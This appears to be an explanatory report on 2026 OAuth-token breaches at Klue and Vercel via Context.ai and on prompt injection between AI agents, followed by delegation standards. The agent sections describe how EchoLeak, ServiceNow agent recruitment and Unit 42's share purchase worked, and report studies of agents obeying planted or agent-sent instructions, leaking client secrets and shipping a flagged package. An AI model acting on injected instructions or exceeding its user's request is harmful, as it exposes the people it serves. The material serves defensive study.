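In January 2026, Gainsight found that Salesforce was ending its customers' connections 30 days after each authorization, even if they were in constant use. Gainsight objected that its connector already replaced its refresh tokens automatically, and Salesforce dropped the limit later that month. That seems a sensible trade for connections in regular use, because automatic replacement makes old copies of a token useless, and administrators who had to approve the same connection every month would probably stop reading the requests.

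### Klue, June 2026

The same kind of theft happened at Klue ten months after Drift. Klue sells Battlecards, which gives sales teams information about their competitors. According to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, an intruder calling itself Icarus used one compromised service account to enter Klue's internal systems, then stole customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce, HubSpot, Slack, Google Drive and several other services. Klue detected the breach on June 12, 2026, and on June 17 Salesforce announced that it had disabled Klue's connection.

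One of the other services was Clari, which now shares a security site with Salesloft. The site also lists new subprocessors, which are outside companies that handle customers' data for a vendor. Salesloft added 1Mind as a subprocessor for services that include Drift, effective May 30, 2026. A business that reconnected Drift after the breach may therefore now depend on another firm it never chose, whether or not anyone there read the announcement.

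## Context.ai and Vercel, 2026: one employee's consent to an AI tool

In 2026, an intruder got into Vercel, a cloud platform where developers host websites and applications, through Context.ai, a small maker of AI agents. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, whereas the companies that lost data through Drift and Gainsight had chosen to connect those products. The intruder got in because a Vercel employee had signed up for one of Context.ai's consumer products with a work account. The intruder then read settings that Vercel stored for its customers, which could include passwords and keys.

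### How Context.ai came to hold the token

Context.ai released AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) describes a product that people could sign up for on their own and use to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets with AI agents. The agents could also act in a user's other applications through connections supplied by another company, which the statement does not name.

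At least one Vercel employee signed up for Context.ai's AI tool with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. This gave Context.ai an OAuth token for an account in Vercel's Google Workspace, which includes mail, files and calendars. Vercel's settings apparently let the employee grant this access without an administrator's approval.

The token's exact scope is not public. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* describes it as broad read access. Arcade's *Vercel ContextAI and the OAuth hoarding problem* (2026) quotes Context.ai's later explanation that its tokens reflected "the scope of access that account held", which could also include write access.

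Arcade also explains why agent products request such broad access. The developer of a calendar tool knows it needs access to the calendar, but the developer of a general assistant can't predict which applications a user will want it to work in, so they request access to all of them. Arcade benefits from this explanation because it sells a service that requests permissions for each tool separately, but the explanation fits a product like AI Office Suite.

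The security firm OX Security, cited in The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), gave a slightly different account of how the employee connected. It said the employee had installed Context.ai's browser extension and signed in to it with the work account. The extension had its own grant to read Google Drive files, and Google removed the extension from its store on March 27. However, Vercel told administrators to look for a different Context.ai application, which fits Context.ai's account better.

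### From the token to Vercel's customers

Context.ai's statement and the security bulletin from Vercel (2026) together give this sequence:

1. In March 2026, an intruder got into the Amazon Web Services environment behind AI Office Suite.
2. Before Context.ai shut the environment down, the intruder probably copied the OAuth tokens of some of the product's users.
3. The intruder used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, and took over the employee's account there.
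4. That account led to the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
5. From there the intruder entered an internal Vercel environment, moved through other systems, and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive".

As with Drift, the stolen token was genuine, so Google's checks would not have exposed the thief. Neither company has explained how the intruder turned an application's access into control of the whole Google account, or how they got from there into the employee's Vercel account.

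Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and developers often use them to store database passwords and payment keys. If a developer marked a variable as sensitive, the application could still use it, but nobody could read it back later. Vercel found no evidence that the intruder had read any variables marked this way. But the option was off by default, according to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), so a developer had to turn it on for each secret.

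Trend Micro also says, citing Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, that Vercel did not encrypt the other settings in storage. But the same article quotes Rauch as saying that Vercel encrypted all of them. Vercel's bulletin supports the quotation, since it says the intruder decrypted the values. The encryption gave little protection because Vercel's systems could reverse it.

Each key could give access to a system outside Vercel. According to Trend Micro, a project usually has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might keep 500 to 1,500 on the platform, although not all would be secrets. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project or account would not remove the danger, because a stolen database password works until someone changes it at the database.

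| What went wrong | Who could have noticed | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee gave an AI tool broad access to a work account | Vercel's administrators, who can list connected applications | The employee, or the administrators by restricting consent |
| An intruder copied tokens from Context.ai | Context.ai | Context.ai |
| The intruder used a token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace | Google and Vercel, from records of the application's activity | Vercel by cancelling the consent grant, or Google by disabling the application |
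| One employee's account led to customers' secrets | Vercel | Vercel, or each customer by marking its secrets as sensitive |

### What the AI agent contributed

The OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, calls the AI system's role "pivotal" because the attack came through it. The monitor labels this reasoning AI-generated. Arcade considers the AI incidental because nobody manipulated a model.

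Arcade is right about the theft itself, but the product's purpose still affected how much the thief gained. An agent meant to work across someone's applications gives its maker a reason to ask for "Allow All". Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security made a similar point to The Hacker News, adding that the companies collecting these broad permissions are usually young and lack mature security programs.

Rauch also said he strongly suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, because they moved fast and understood Vercel well. Those signs are weak evidence of AI use, since ordinary scripts are also fast and an intruder can learn how a platform works from its documentation. Vercel's bulletin mentions the attackers' speed and knowledge but does not attribute them to AI.

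### The malware theory and a corrected date

How the intruder got into Context.ai is less certain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February, after the employee downloaded cheats for an online game. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. Hudson Rock, which sells information about such infections, considered it "highly probable" that the intruder got in this way.

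It bases this theory on timing and on having no record of any other infected computer at Context.ai. The theory is plausible, but one company's database can't rule out other routes. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) called the link unconfirmed. Trend Micro labels the infection "confirmed" and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement does not mention malware and so doesn't support the label.

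The infected computer had also been used to manage a Context.ai project hosted on Vercel, so Context.ai seems to have been a Vercel customer, though Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. Hudson Rock suggested that the stolen logins had helped the intruder move into Vercel's infrastructure. Vercel, which was better placed to know the route, said instead that the intruder got in through a Vercel employee's Google account.

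Trend Micro first reported that the intrusion began around June 2024, which would have left the intruder undetected for 22 months. On April 21 it corrected the start to February 2026, about two months before disclosure. It also withdrew wording that had overstated how many of Vercel's customers were exposed. The original date was already hard to reconcile with Context.ai's account, because AI Office Suite did not exist until June 2025.

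### An anonymous seller

Around the time Vercel disclosed the breach, someone using the name ShinyHunters offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million. The offer included source code and 580 employee records, according to TechRadar's *'We've identified a security incident'*. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reported the seller's boast that a buyer could use the data for "the largest supply chain attack ever". The post later disappeared.

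The ShinyHunters group denied involvement, and Google's Austin Larsen thought the seller was probably an imposter using a famous name. Larsen added that the risk to customers was real whoever was responsible.

Vercel checked the most alarming part of the claim with GitHub, Microsoft, the package registry npm and the security firm Socket, and together they confirmed that nobody had tampered with its software packages. Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, and many developers install its packages, so an intruder who altered one could have reached far more organizations than Vercel's own customers. The check did not establish whether the seller had any source code or employee records.

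### Who knew what, and when

The infection's date in the table comes from The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer | Hudson Rock had the stolen data by about March 20 | Reported by Hudson Rock; its role in the breach is inferred |
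| March | An intruder enters Context.ai's Amazon environment | Context.ai, its investigators and one customer | Confirmed by Context.ai |
| March | The intruder copies users' tokens | Apparently only the intruder | "Likely", according to Context.ai |
| No date published | The intruder enters Vercel | Unknown | Confirmed by Vercel |
| April 10 | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked key | OpenAI and the customer | One customer's report |
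| April 19 | Vercel and Context.ai publish statements | The public | Confirmed |

Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March, hired CrowdStrike and closed the environment. It notified one customer it had identified as affected. It did not learn until April, after Vercel gave it information, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens too. It then contacted the other customers it considered affected. Context.ai has not said which day in March it found the intruder, so the gap before the public statements of April 19 could be anywhere from 19 to 49 days.

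Context.ai could have acted sooner without knowing exactly what the intruder had copied. It had built AI Office Suite to use tokens, and the intruder had been inside the environment that ran it. Seven months earlier, Google had told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Doing the same would have caused little disruption, because Context.ai was shutting the product down and its users would soon have lost their connections anyway. Closing the servers did not by itself cancel the tokens, and a copy kept elsewhere can still work at Google.

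An earlier warning might have prevented the breach at Vercel or only shortened it, depending on when the intruder first used the token. Trend Micro dates that first use to March and marks it as confirmed, but neither Context.ai's statement nor Vercel's gives a date.

The warning would also have had to reach the right people. Context.ai knew Vercel's employee as a user of a consumer product, so it would presumably have sent a notice to that person, who might have ignored it if they had tried the product once and forgotten it. If Vercel had been a business customer, Context.ai would more likely have had a contact there whose job included handling such notices.

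Hudson Rock had the infected employee's data more than a month before it published its report. It argued that Context.ai could have prevented the whole attack by finding the infection and cancelling the exposed logins immediately. This is true only if the intruder first used those logins after Context.ai could have cancelled them.

A Vercel customer said OpenAI had warned them on April 10 about a leaked key that they had stored only on Vercel. Trend Micro explains that OpenAI usually sends such alerts when it finds a key somewhere public. If the customer was right, at least one secret was already exposed nine days before Vercel told its customers to replace theirs. As Trend Micro cautions, this is a single report, and it does not show that Vercel knew about the breach on April 10. OpenAI could recognize its own key but had no obvious way to tell that it came from Vercel.

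Vercel's bulletin does not say when or how the company first noticed the intruder. A comment in IT Brief Australia notes that login logs may not record a thief's use of an application's token, though the activity can leave records elsewhere. According to Trend Micro, Google Workspace keeps its OAuth logs for six months on many subscriptions, so investigators should have had the entries from February onward.

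### Each company's account of the cause

Vercel's bulletin says the incident "originated with a compromise of Context.ai", a tool used by a Vercel employee. It does not mention the "Allow All" grant or the settings that permitted it. Context.ai stresses both, and says Vercel's configuration "appear[s] to have allowed" the employee to grant broad access to the company's Workspace. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* observed that each company at least partly blamed the other.

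Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Context.ai built a product that accepted far more access than most tasks need, then lost the token. Vercel let an employee grant that access without review. Context.ai bears more responsibility for the delay, since it knew first that an intruder had been in its systems.

Vercel's customers have more reason to ask about the later steps. An intruder can take over an employee's account in many ways that involve no AI tool, such as stealing a password or a laptop. At Vercel, an intruder could start from one such account and work toward customers' secrets, which were readable unless the customer had changed a setting. Vercel could have blocked that path without any help from Context.ai.

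### Could a vendor review have caught it?

Companies commonly review a vendor's security before signing a contract. Forrester argues that this process could not catch Context.ai because there was no purchase to trigger a review. The tool had not gone through the usual contract and approval steps, yet it could read company data and act under an employee's identity. Lema's *What vendor risk teams can learn from the Vercel breach* agrees that even a mature review program would probably have missed it, since there was "no formal relationship to review".

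The argument holds for reviews that begin with a contract or an invoice, but Vercel could have found the tool another way. Google Workspace gives administrators a list of the applications that employees have connected, and both Hudson Rock and Wiz directed companies to it after the breach. A review that began with this list would have included Context.ai whether or not anyone had paid for it. Forrester recommends a similar review, with the closest scrutiny for applications that have the most access.

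Finding the tool would have been only the first step. A reviewer in late 2025 might well have approved Context.ai, because the reported malware infection and the March intrusion had not yet happened. Thieves used Salesloft's and Gainsight's tokens even though both vendors had business relationships with the companies that connected their products. Lema adds that a tool can gain more access after it passes a review, so a single check goes out of date.

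Limits on consent would have been more reliable, because they don't depend on predicting which vendor someone will break into. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* says that a rule denying access by default would have stopped the employee from granting it. If Vercel had approved Context.ai only for, say, a single folder, the stolen token would have been much less useful to the attacker.

Such a rule makes employees wait for approval and requires administrators to read every request. Forrester notes that employees who click "allow all" are making a security decision, though they see it as an obvious way to get more done. If approval takes weeks, some may copy company files into personal accounts, where their employer can see even less. A company can make this less likely by quickly approving tools that need little access and saving the longer review for those that request access to whole mailboxes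 or drives.

### More compromised accounts

Vercel widened its investigation and reported on April 22 that the same intruder had compromised a small number of additional customer accounts. It also reported finding a small number of accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to Context.ai.

Vercel first described the second group as having "evidence of prior compromise", possibly through malware or social engineering (*Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed*, TechRadar, 2026). Some readers could have taken this to mean an earlier breach at Vercel. By April 24, Vercel was saying that these compromises "do not appear to have originated on Vercel systems" (Apostol, 2026, *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*). The bulletin now adds that they are not evidence of an earlier incident at Vercel.

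At about the same time, Rauch said that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and that someone was spreading malware to find valuable tokens, including keys to Vercel accounts. This is compatible with the bulletin because the same people could have stolen keys directly from some customers' computers, though Vercel has not said that they did.

Vercel warned that the compromise could affect the Context.ai application's hundreds of users across many organizations, but neither company named another victim in its statement. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026, after completing its repairs. Its bulletin still does not include the number of customers affected.

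### What Vercel changed

Vercel's main repair was to make new environment variables sensitive by default. According to the April release notes for its command-line tool, the change covered variables for live applications and previews, while those for development on a programmer's own machine stayed readable. Vercel also gave teams a page showing all their environment variables and made the activity log easier to use. The new default would probably have protected many of the secrets exposed in this breach, but customers still had to replace the values the intruder had already read.

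In July, Vercel began hiding sensitive values in build logs, the records produced when it prepares an application to run. It hides only values of at least 32 characters, so a shorter password could still appear (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*).

Vercel later replaced the "sensitive" switch for environment variables with two types, Config and Secret. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* says that team members can read a Config value after saving it but cannot read a Secret. This is clearer than a switch because developers have to decide what kind of value they are saving. Vercel also retired a rule that let a team require every environment variable to be sensitive, on the grounds that it covered values that were not secret. Teams that had relied on the rule now depend more on each developer choosing the right type.

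The product changes listed in Vercel's bulletin concern customers' settings and logs, not which applications Vercel's own employees can connect to their work accounts. Vercel may have tightened its controls on those connections without announcing it, but customers can't tell from the bulletin.

In August, Vercel released Vercel Connect, which addresses the problem illustrated by the Context.ai breach, though the announcement does not present it as a response to the breach. The product issues short-lived tokens that cover only the task at hand, so developers no longer have to store long-lived ones for their agents. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) argues that a vault makes a token harder to steal "but no less dangerous once stolen". How narrow the new tokens can be depends on the service the agent connects to. GitHub, for example, can limit one to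 reading a single repository. A stolen token would soon expire, but customers would rely on Vercel to decide correctly which program may have the next one.

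## When one AI agent acts on another's request

The intruders in the breaches described so far all needed a credential they should not have had. Prompt injection can make an AI agent do similar damage with its own valid token. Researchers disclosed three examples in 2025, two in commercial products and one in a laboratory, but named no real victims.

### Why the identity checks pass

*PCM* (2026), which proposes a protocol for messages between agents, gives the example of agent A asking agent B to refund $120 on an order. An outsider may have planted the request in something A read, or A's model may have mistaken a failed operation for a successful one. Encryption and signatures prove only that the message came from A, not that A's claims are true.

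If A and B belong to different companies, the refund could go wrong like this:

1. B's company checks A's credential and correctly identifies A as a business partner's agent.
2. A reads a message from an outsider, which it has permission to do, and takes an instruction in it as part of its work.
3. A asks B for the refund. The signature is valid, and nobody has altered the request on the way.
4. B's model accepts the request and calls the payment service with B's own token.
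5. The token passes all of the payment service's checks, because it is genuine and B has permission to issue refunds.

No step checks whether anyone at A's company wanted the refund. B has become a confused deputy, and its logs show an ordinary request from a known partner.

B's company can't easily trace a request back past the agent that sent it. *A2ABreak* (2026) examines Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 for agents to find each other and exchange tasks. A2A deliberately hides each agent's reasoning and tool use from the other agent's company. This protects trade secrets and lets different vendors' agents work together, but a company that hands a task to another company's agent has no way to verify what that agent does with it.

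### EchoLeak: an email from outside

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organization's mail, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) of Aim Labs reported that an email from outside could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. According to SecurityWeek, the leak happened when the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned.

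The data at risk was whatever was in Copilot's context at that moment, such as the conversation so far and any files it had retrieved. Copilot had permission to read both the email and the files, but nothing reliably stopped an outsider's text from directing its use of internal data. Microsoft's filter for such emails missed this one. Ravia explained that training a good filter takes many realistic examples of prompt injection, which are scarce.

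Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public learned of it on June 11. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent the leak, so only Microsoft could have stopped it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

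Ravia called EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application of this kind that criminals could have used. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The underlying design problem was not new, though leaking data without a click may well have been. Willison expects such leaks wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out. This description is more useful to a company choosing an agent, because the company can check for those conditions without knowing how any particular attack works.

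### ServiceNow: a ticket inside one company

Companies use ServiceNow to manage support tickets, among other records. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and hand over work they can't do alone. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested what happened when an administrator's agent read a ticket written by a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. The agent recruited a second agent that could change records, and the user could then read the contents of a restricted ticket.

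In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user an administrator's role and to email records out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The ordinary access rules still denied the ticket's author direct access. But the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, and the rules did not account for who had written the text the agents were following.

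Costello published the finding in November 2025. ServiceNow had told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes Costello as saying "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

Customers therefore had to decide on a remedy themselves. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring these agents, advised companies to require a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends mail. It also advised dividing agents into separate teams, so that an agent with few powers can't recruit one with many. By default, ServiceNow puts agents published to the same chat assistant in one team and lets them find each other. AppOmni found that users often don't realize this, which weakens the case for leaving the fix to them.

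The tests took place inside a single ServiceNow environment, and AppOmni reported no real attack. A company that lets suppliers or customers write tickets could face the same problem with the text they submit.

### An unrequested purchase of ten shares

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the problem with two agents connected through A2A. A user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and it passed the request to a research assistant that played the part of an outside service under an attacker's control. The research assistant supplied the news, but in the same session also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for.

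In a second test, the financial assistant disclosed its own configuration and the user's earlier conversation. An ordinary product would probably have shown the user only the final news summary.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the technique used in a real attack. It expects the same weakness in any protocol that lets agents hold a continuing conversation. A hostile agent can adapt each message to the previous reply, which a planted document can't do. Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls every agent.

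Unit 42 mainly recommends that a person confirm any sensitive action through a channel the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. It also suggests comparing each incoming message with the user's original request and showing users what their agent is doing. Agents can prove their identity with signed cards, but Unit 42 concedes that these stop only impostors. A genuine partner's agent would still pass the check after an attacker took it over.

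| Disclosure | Did it cross an organizational boundary? | Known exploitation | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, an outsider's email could cause internal data to leave | None, according to Microsoft | Microsoft, which patched it |
| ServiceNow agents | No, although agents could also send email out | None reported by AppOmni | ServiceNow by changing its defaults, or each customer by changing its settings |
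| Unit 42's share purchase | Only in simulation, since Unit 42 ran both agents | None seen by Unit 42 | The financial assistant's operator, by requiring approval for trades |

### Do models trust other agents more than people?

Unit 42 attributes its result partly to agents' habit of trusting other agents. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested for this habit in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, using 18 models available by July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried three routes to get each model to run malicious software: a direct request from a user, text hidden in a document, and a request from another agent. For each route, they used six versions of the request and ran each version up to three times. A model counted as vulnerable if it complied even once.

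| Source of the request | Models that complied at least once | Share of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 | 94.4% |
| Document | 15 | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 18 | 100% |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The evidence is thinner than the 100% compliance rate suggests, because only one of the models that complied with the agent had refused the user, and three had refused the instructions in the document.

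The scoring also doesn't show how often each model complied. If a model complied on 10% of tries, and the tries were independent, it would have about an 85% chance of complying at least once in 18, so it would usually get the same score as a model that complied every time. The conditions also differed in more than who made the request. The second agent's sole job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it may have obeyed because of that role as much as because it trusted a fellow agent.

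The newer *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. It gave 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, two versions of 696 requests, one from a human and one from a requester that said it was an AI agent. Each model answered each version once, for a total of 33,408 responses. Most of the requests sought help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. The other 192 were controls that models tend to refuse even though they shift no power.

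Models refused requests from an AI agent more often than requests from a human. The odds of refusal were 2.0 to 2.2 times as high for the agent on requests about power, and 1.4 times as high on the control requests. When a model's decision on a power request differed between the two requesters, it shifted toward refusing the agent in 71% to 76% of cases, depending on the type of request. More capable models showed a larger gap on power requests.

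However, these models only gave advice, had no tools, answered a single message, and ran with reasoning turned off. Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that models might treat an agent acting through tools differently, and that a bias against agents gives agents a reason to pose as humans. They also cite a 2026 paper by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah whose title states that models leak more personal data to agents than to humans, which is the opposite bias.

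The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that newer models have become more suspicious of other agents. To find out, researchers would have to give current models working tools, send them the same harmful request from a user and from an agent, and report how often each model complied across all tries.

Other experiments suggest that how text reaches an agent can matter as much as who sent it. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.1 trusted false data 0% of the time when researchers pasted it in as text, and 100% of the time when it arrived through a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each behaved almost the same either way. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) confirmed 104 vulnerabilities in installed skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent, but reproduced only 33 of them when agents received the same text as an ordinary prompt. A model that does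 well in a chat window may therefore do badly when similar text comes through a connection that its developers told it to use.

An agent's assigned status may also affect whether it complies with a request. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents given a lower status were more likely to comply with unsafe requests when the requester had a higher status. That could matter between companies, where one agent may represent a large customer and the other a small supplier.

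### Recent agents that took each other's word

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of agents working for different organizations, though it involved no attacker. It covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including contract negotiations, purchases and security incidents. The agents ran on recent models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own files and credentials and worked for its own client.

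Agents checked each other's claims only when the system's rules forced a comparison. No agent in any run went back to a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes noticed a contradiction and still failed to act on it. In one software scenario, a security agent flagged a malicious package, and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

Agents also gave away information their clients wanted kept private. Buyers' agents routinely told sellers about confidential spending limits. In a dispute over poor service, the two sides agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome, although the vendor's agent had disclosed details it was supposed to withhold. A company that judged its agent only by the settlement would have missed the disclosure.

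Shekkizhar and colleagues did not compare requests from agents with requests from users, and they relied heavily on automated tagging, which may have missed some cases. They also caution that their results show which failures occur, not how often. Even so, agents that don't check a partner's honest mistakes seem unlikely to catch deliberate lies.

### Models that resist, or permissions that hold

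Some researchers want to train models to recognize and refuse such requests, and some models already do this well. In one set of tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted instructions never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in either of the two agent programs it ran in. *AgentAudit* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 more than 90 out of 100 on a test that put hostile instructions in email, while GPT-5 scored 30, the maximum for a model that fails critically. A company's safety may therefore depend on which model its vendor uses.

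Usefulness is another reason to build better models. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, points out that outside text often contains instructions an agent ought to follow. For example, a website may tell it to enter a confirmation code from the user's inbox. An agent that ignored all instructions in outside text would be safe from many attacks but fail at ordinary tasks. Deciding which instructions to follow requires judgement about what the user wants, which a fixed rule often can't supply.

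Even if a model resisted all of 300 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would expect about ten to work. *DTap* also found that attacks developed against GPT-5.1 carried over to other models, most strongly to Gemini 3 Pro, so one successful text could affect many companies. GPT-5.1 often carried out a harmful action before it wrote a refusal, so anyone who judged it only by its final answer would have thought it had resisted.

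Other researchers therefore favor permissions that limit the damage even when a model is deceived. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes between information that can inform an agent's decisions and authority to act. A document can supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory can supply the recipient's address, but neither should be able to approve sending more data. One system it surveys, ToolFence, checks where the sensitive values in an agent's request came from and whether the request stays within a budget.

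Shekkizhar and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this approach. In one of their scenarios, deceptive agents bid in a sealed-bid auction that always went to the highest authorized bid. Their deception gained them nothing, even though nobody had to detect it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes two other protections that don't rely on the model. An agent can work with placeholders while a trusted program fills in the real data at the last moment, so the agent never holds anything worth leaking. A cancellation window gives people time to reverse a commitment before it becomes binding.

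Permissions also fail when they are incomplete. Microsoft set fixed limits on where Copilot's answers could send data, but Aim Labs found a way past them. ServiceNow lets administrators require approval for each of an agent's tools, but another setting, off by default, can override that requirement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that such protections depend on accurate rules and on checks that cover every route to the data.

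The rules can also permit a harmful action, like B's refund. *PCM* proposes that agents support their claims with records made by a service they can't control. These records could reveal that a purchase never happened, but not that the buyer in a real purchase never asked for a refund.

Some of the proposed permissions also depend on a model. Unit 42 suggests comparing each message with the user's original request, which requires software that can judge meaning. Some of the systems in the access-control survey use similar judgements to decide what an agent's token should cover. Text that deceives the agent might also deceive this software. Requiring the user to approve every trade on her phone avoids this weakness but takes up her time.

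Permissions should come first for requests between companies. A company can choose a resistant model for its own agent but not for its partner's, and under A2A it can't see what the partner's model is doing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that the companies test their combined system together, because none of them can test all of it alone. Until they do, each company can at least set limits on its own payment service that apply whatever model its partner uses. The model's judgement still matters within those limits. An agent allowed to refund up to $120 an order could refund $120 on every order unless a daily budget stops it or its model detects a problem.

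## Standards for delegating authority between organizations

A company that receives a request from a partner's agent can usually confirm which agent sent it, but not who set the task or what that person allowed. Several proposed standards would attach this information to the request. Much of the work happens at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and many drafts never become standards. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the IETF's OAuth working group alone. DeCock works for Duende, which sells identity software.

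### What a token can record about a delegation chain

Token Exchange (Jones et al., 2020) is a standard for trading one token for another. A request can include both a subject token, which identifies the person the work is for, and an actor token, which identifies the program that will do it. With only a subject token, the program can impersonate the person but can't act as her delegate. If the request also includes an actor token, the identity provider can, subject to its policy, issue a token that names both the person and the program.

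The new token's subject field still names the person, while its actor field names the program now acting for her. If that program's request leads to another exchange, the identity provider can place the old actor field inside the new one. The nested fields list the actors in order, from the current one on the outside to the earliest on the inside.

Suppose the employee at pump maker A asks vendor B's shipping agent to send a pump abroad. She lets it book a truck, buy insurance and file a customs declaration. B's agent buys the insurance itself and asks the booking agent at freight company C to do the rest. C's agent books the truck and hands the declaration to D, a customs broker. Authority passes three times: from the employee to B, from B to C, and from C to D. The tokens for the second and third hops might contain the following:

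| Field | Second hop: B's agent calls C | Third hop: C's agent calls D |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | C's identity provider | D's identity provider |
| Subject | The employee at A | The employee at A |
| Intended recipient | C's booking service | D's customs service |
| Current actor | B's shipping agent | C's booking agent |
| Earlier actor | None | B's shipping agent |
| Scope | Book a truck, file a customs declaration | File a customs declaration |
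| Expires after | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

D can see that C's agent is calling and that B's agent was involved earlier. But the standard requires D to base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, and the standard gives D no way to check that the history is complete.

A token can name in advance who may act for its subject. A's identity provider could use this to let only B's agent obtain a delegated token for the employee. "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" (Jones et al.) lets each identity provider decide whether a program must prove its identity before exchanging a token, but warns that without this check a thief could exchange one stolen token for others.

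### Crossing from one identity provider to another

B and C have separate identity providers, and C's has no reason to accept a token that B's issued for its own services. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with an older OAuth standard to get across the boundary:

1. B's agent finds out which identity provider issues tokens for C's service.
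2. The agent gives B's identity provider the token it holds and asks for a grant addressed to C's identity provider.
3. B's identity provider checks the request and returns a signed, short-lived grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to C's identity provider, which checks the signature, the intended recipient and the subject.
5. C's identity provider issues its own access token, and the agent uses it to call C's service.

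C's agent repeats the procedure to reach D. At each boundary, the two identity providers must already have an agreement, usually an exchange of the public keys that verify each other's signatures. D doesn't need to trust B directly, but it must trust C's judgment of B.

C's identity provider must refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject. It may be unable to identify A's employee, because C has no relationship with A and no account for her. The draft lets either identity provider translate the subject's identifier, so C might know her as one of B's customer contacts. C would then need B's help to trace her.

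An identity provider can also remove details that the other company doesn't need. In the draft's example, a bank has a customer with a premium account and a $10,000 transaction limit, but it tells a payment company only about the limit. DeCock describes a related proposal for transaction tokens, which companies use internally to record who started a transaction and why. These tokens can reveal how a company's systems fit together, so under the proposal the company keeps them internal and sends its partner a grant with only the necessary facts.

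Two rules in the draft address problems that appeared in the breaches. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise addressing each grant to one identity provider, so that C can't present B's grant to D. They also advise C's identity provider not to issue refresh tokens to B's agent, since these would let the agent keep accessing C after the user had logged out or lost her rights at B. If Salesforce connections had followed the second rule, Drift and Gainsight would not have needed to store long-lived Salesforce tokens. The draft does allow B's identity provider to issue refresh tokens to B's own programs, so a long-lived credential may still exist, but B can cancel it.

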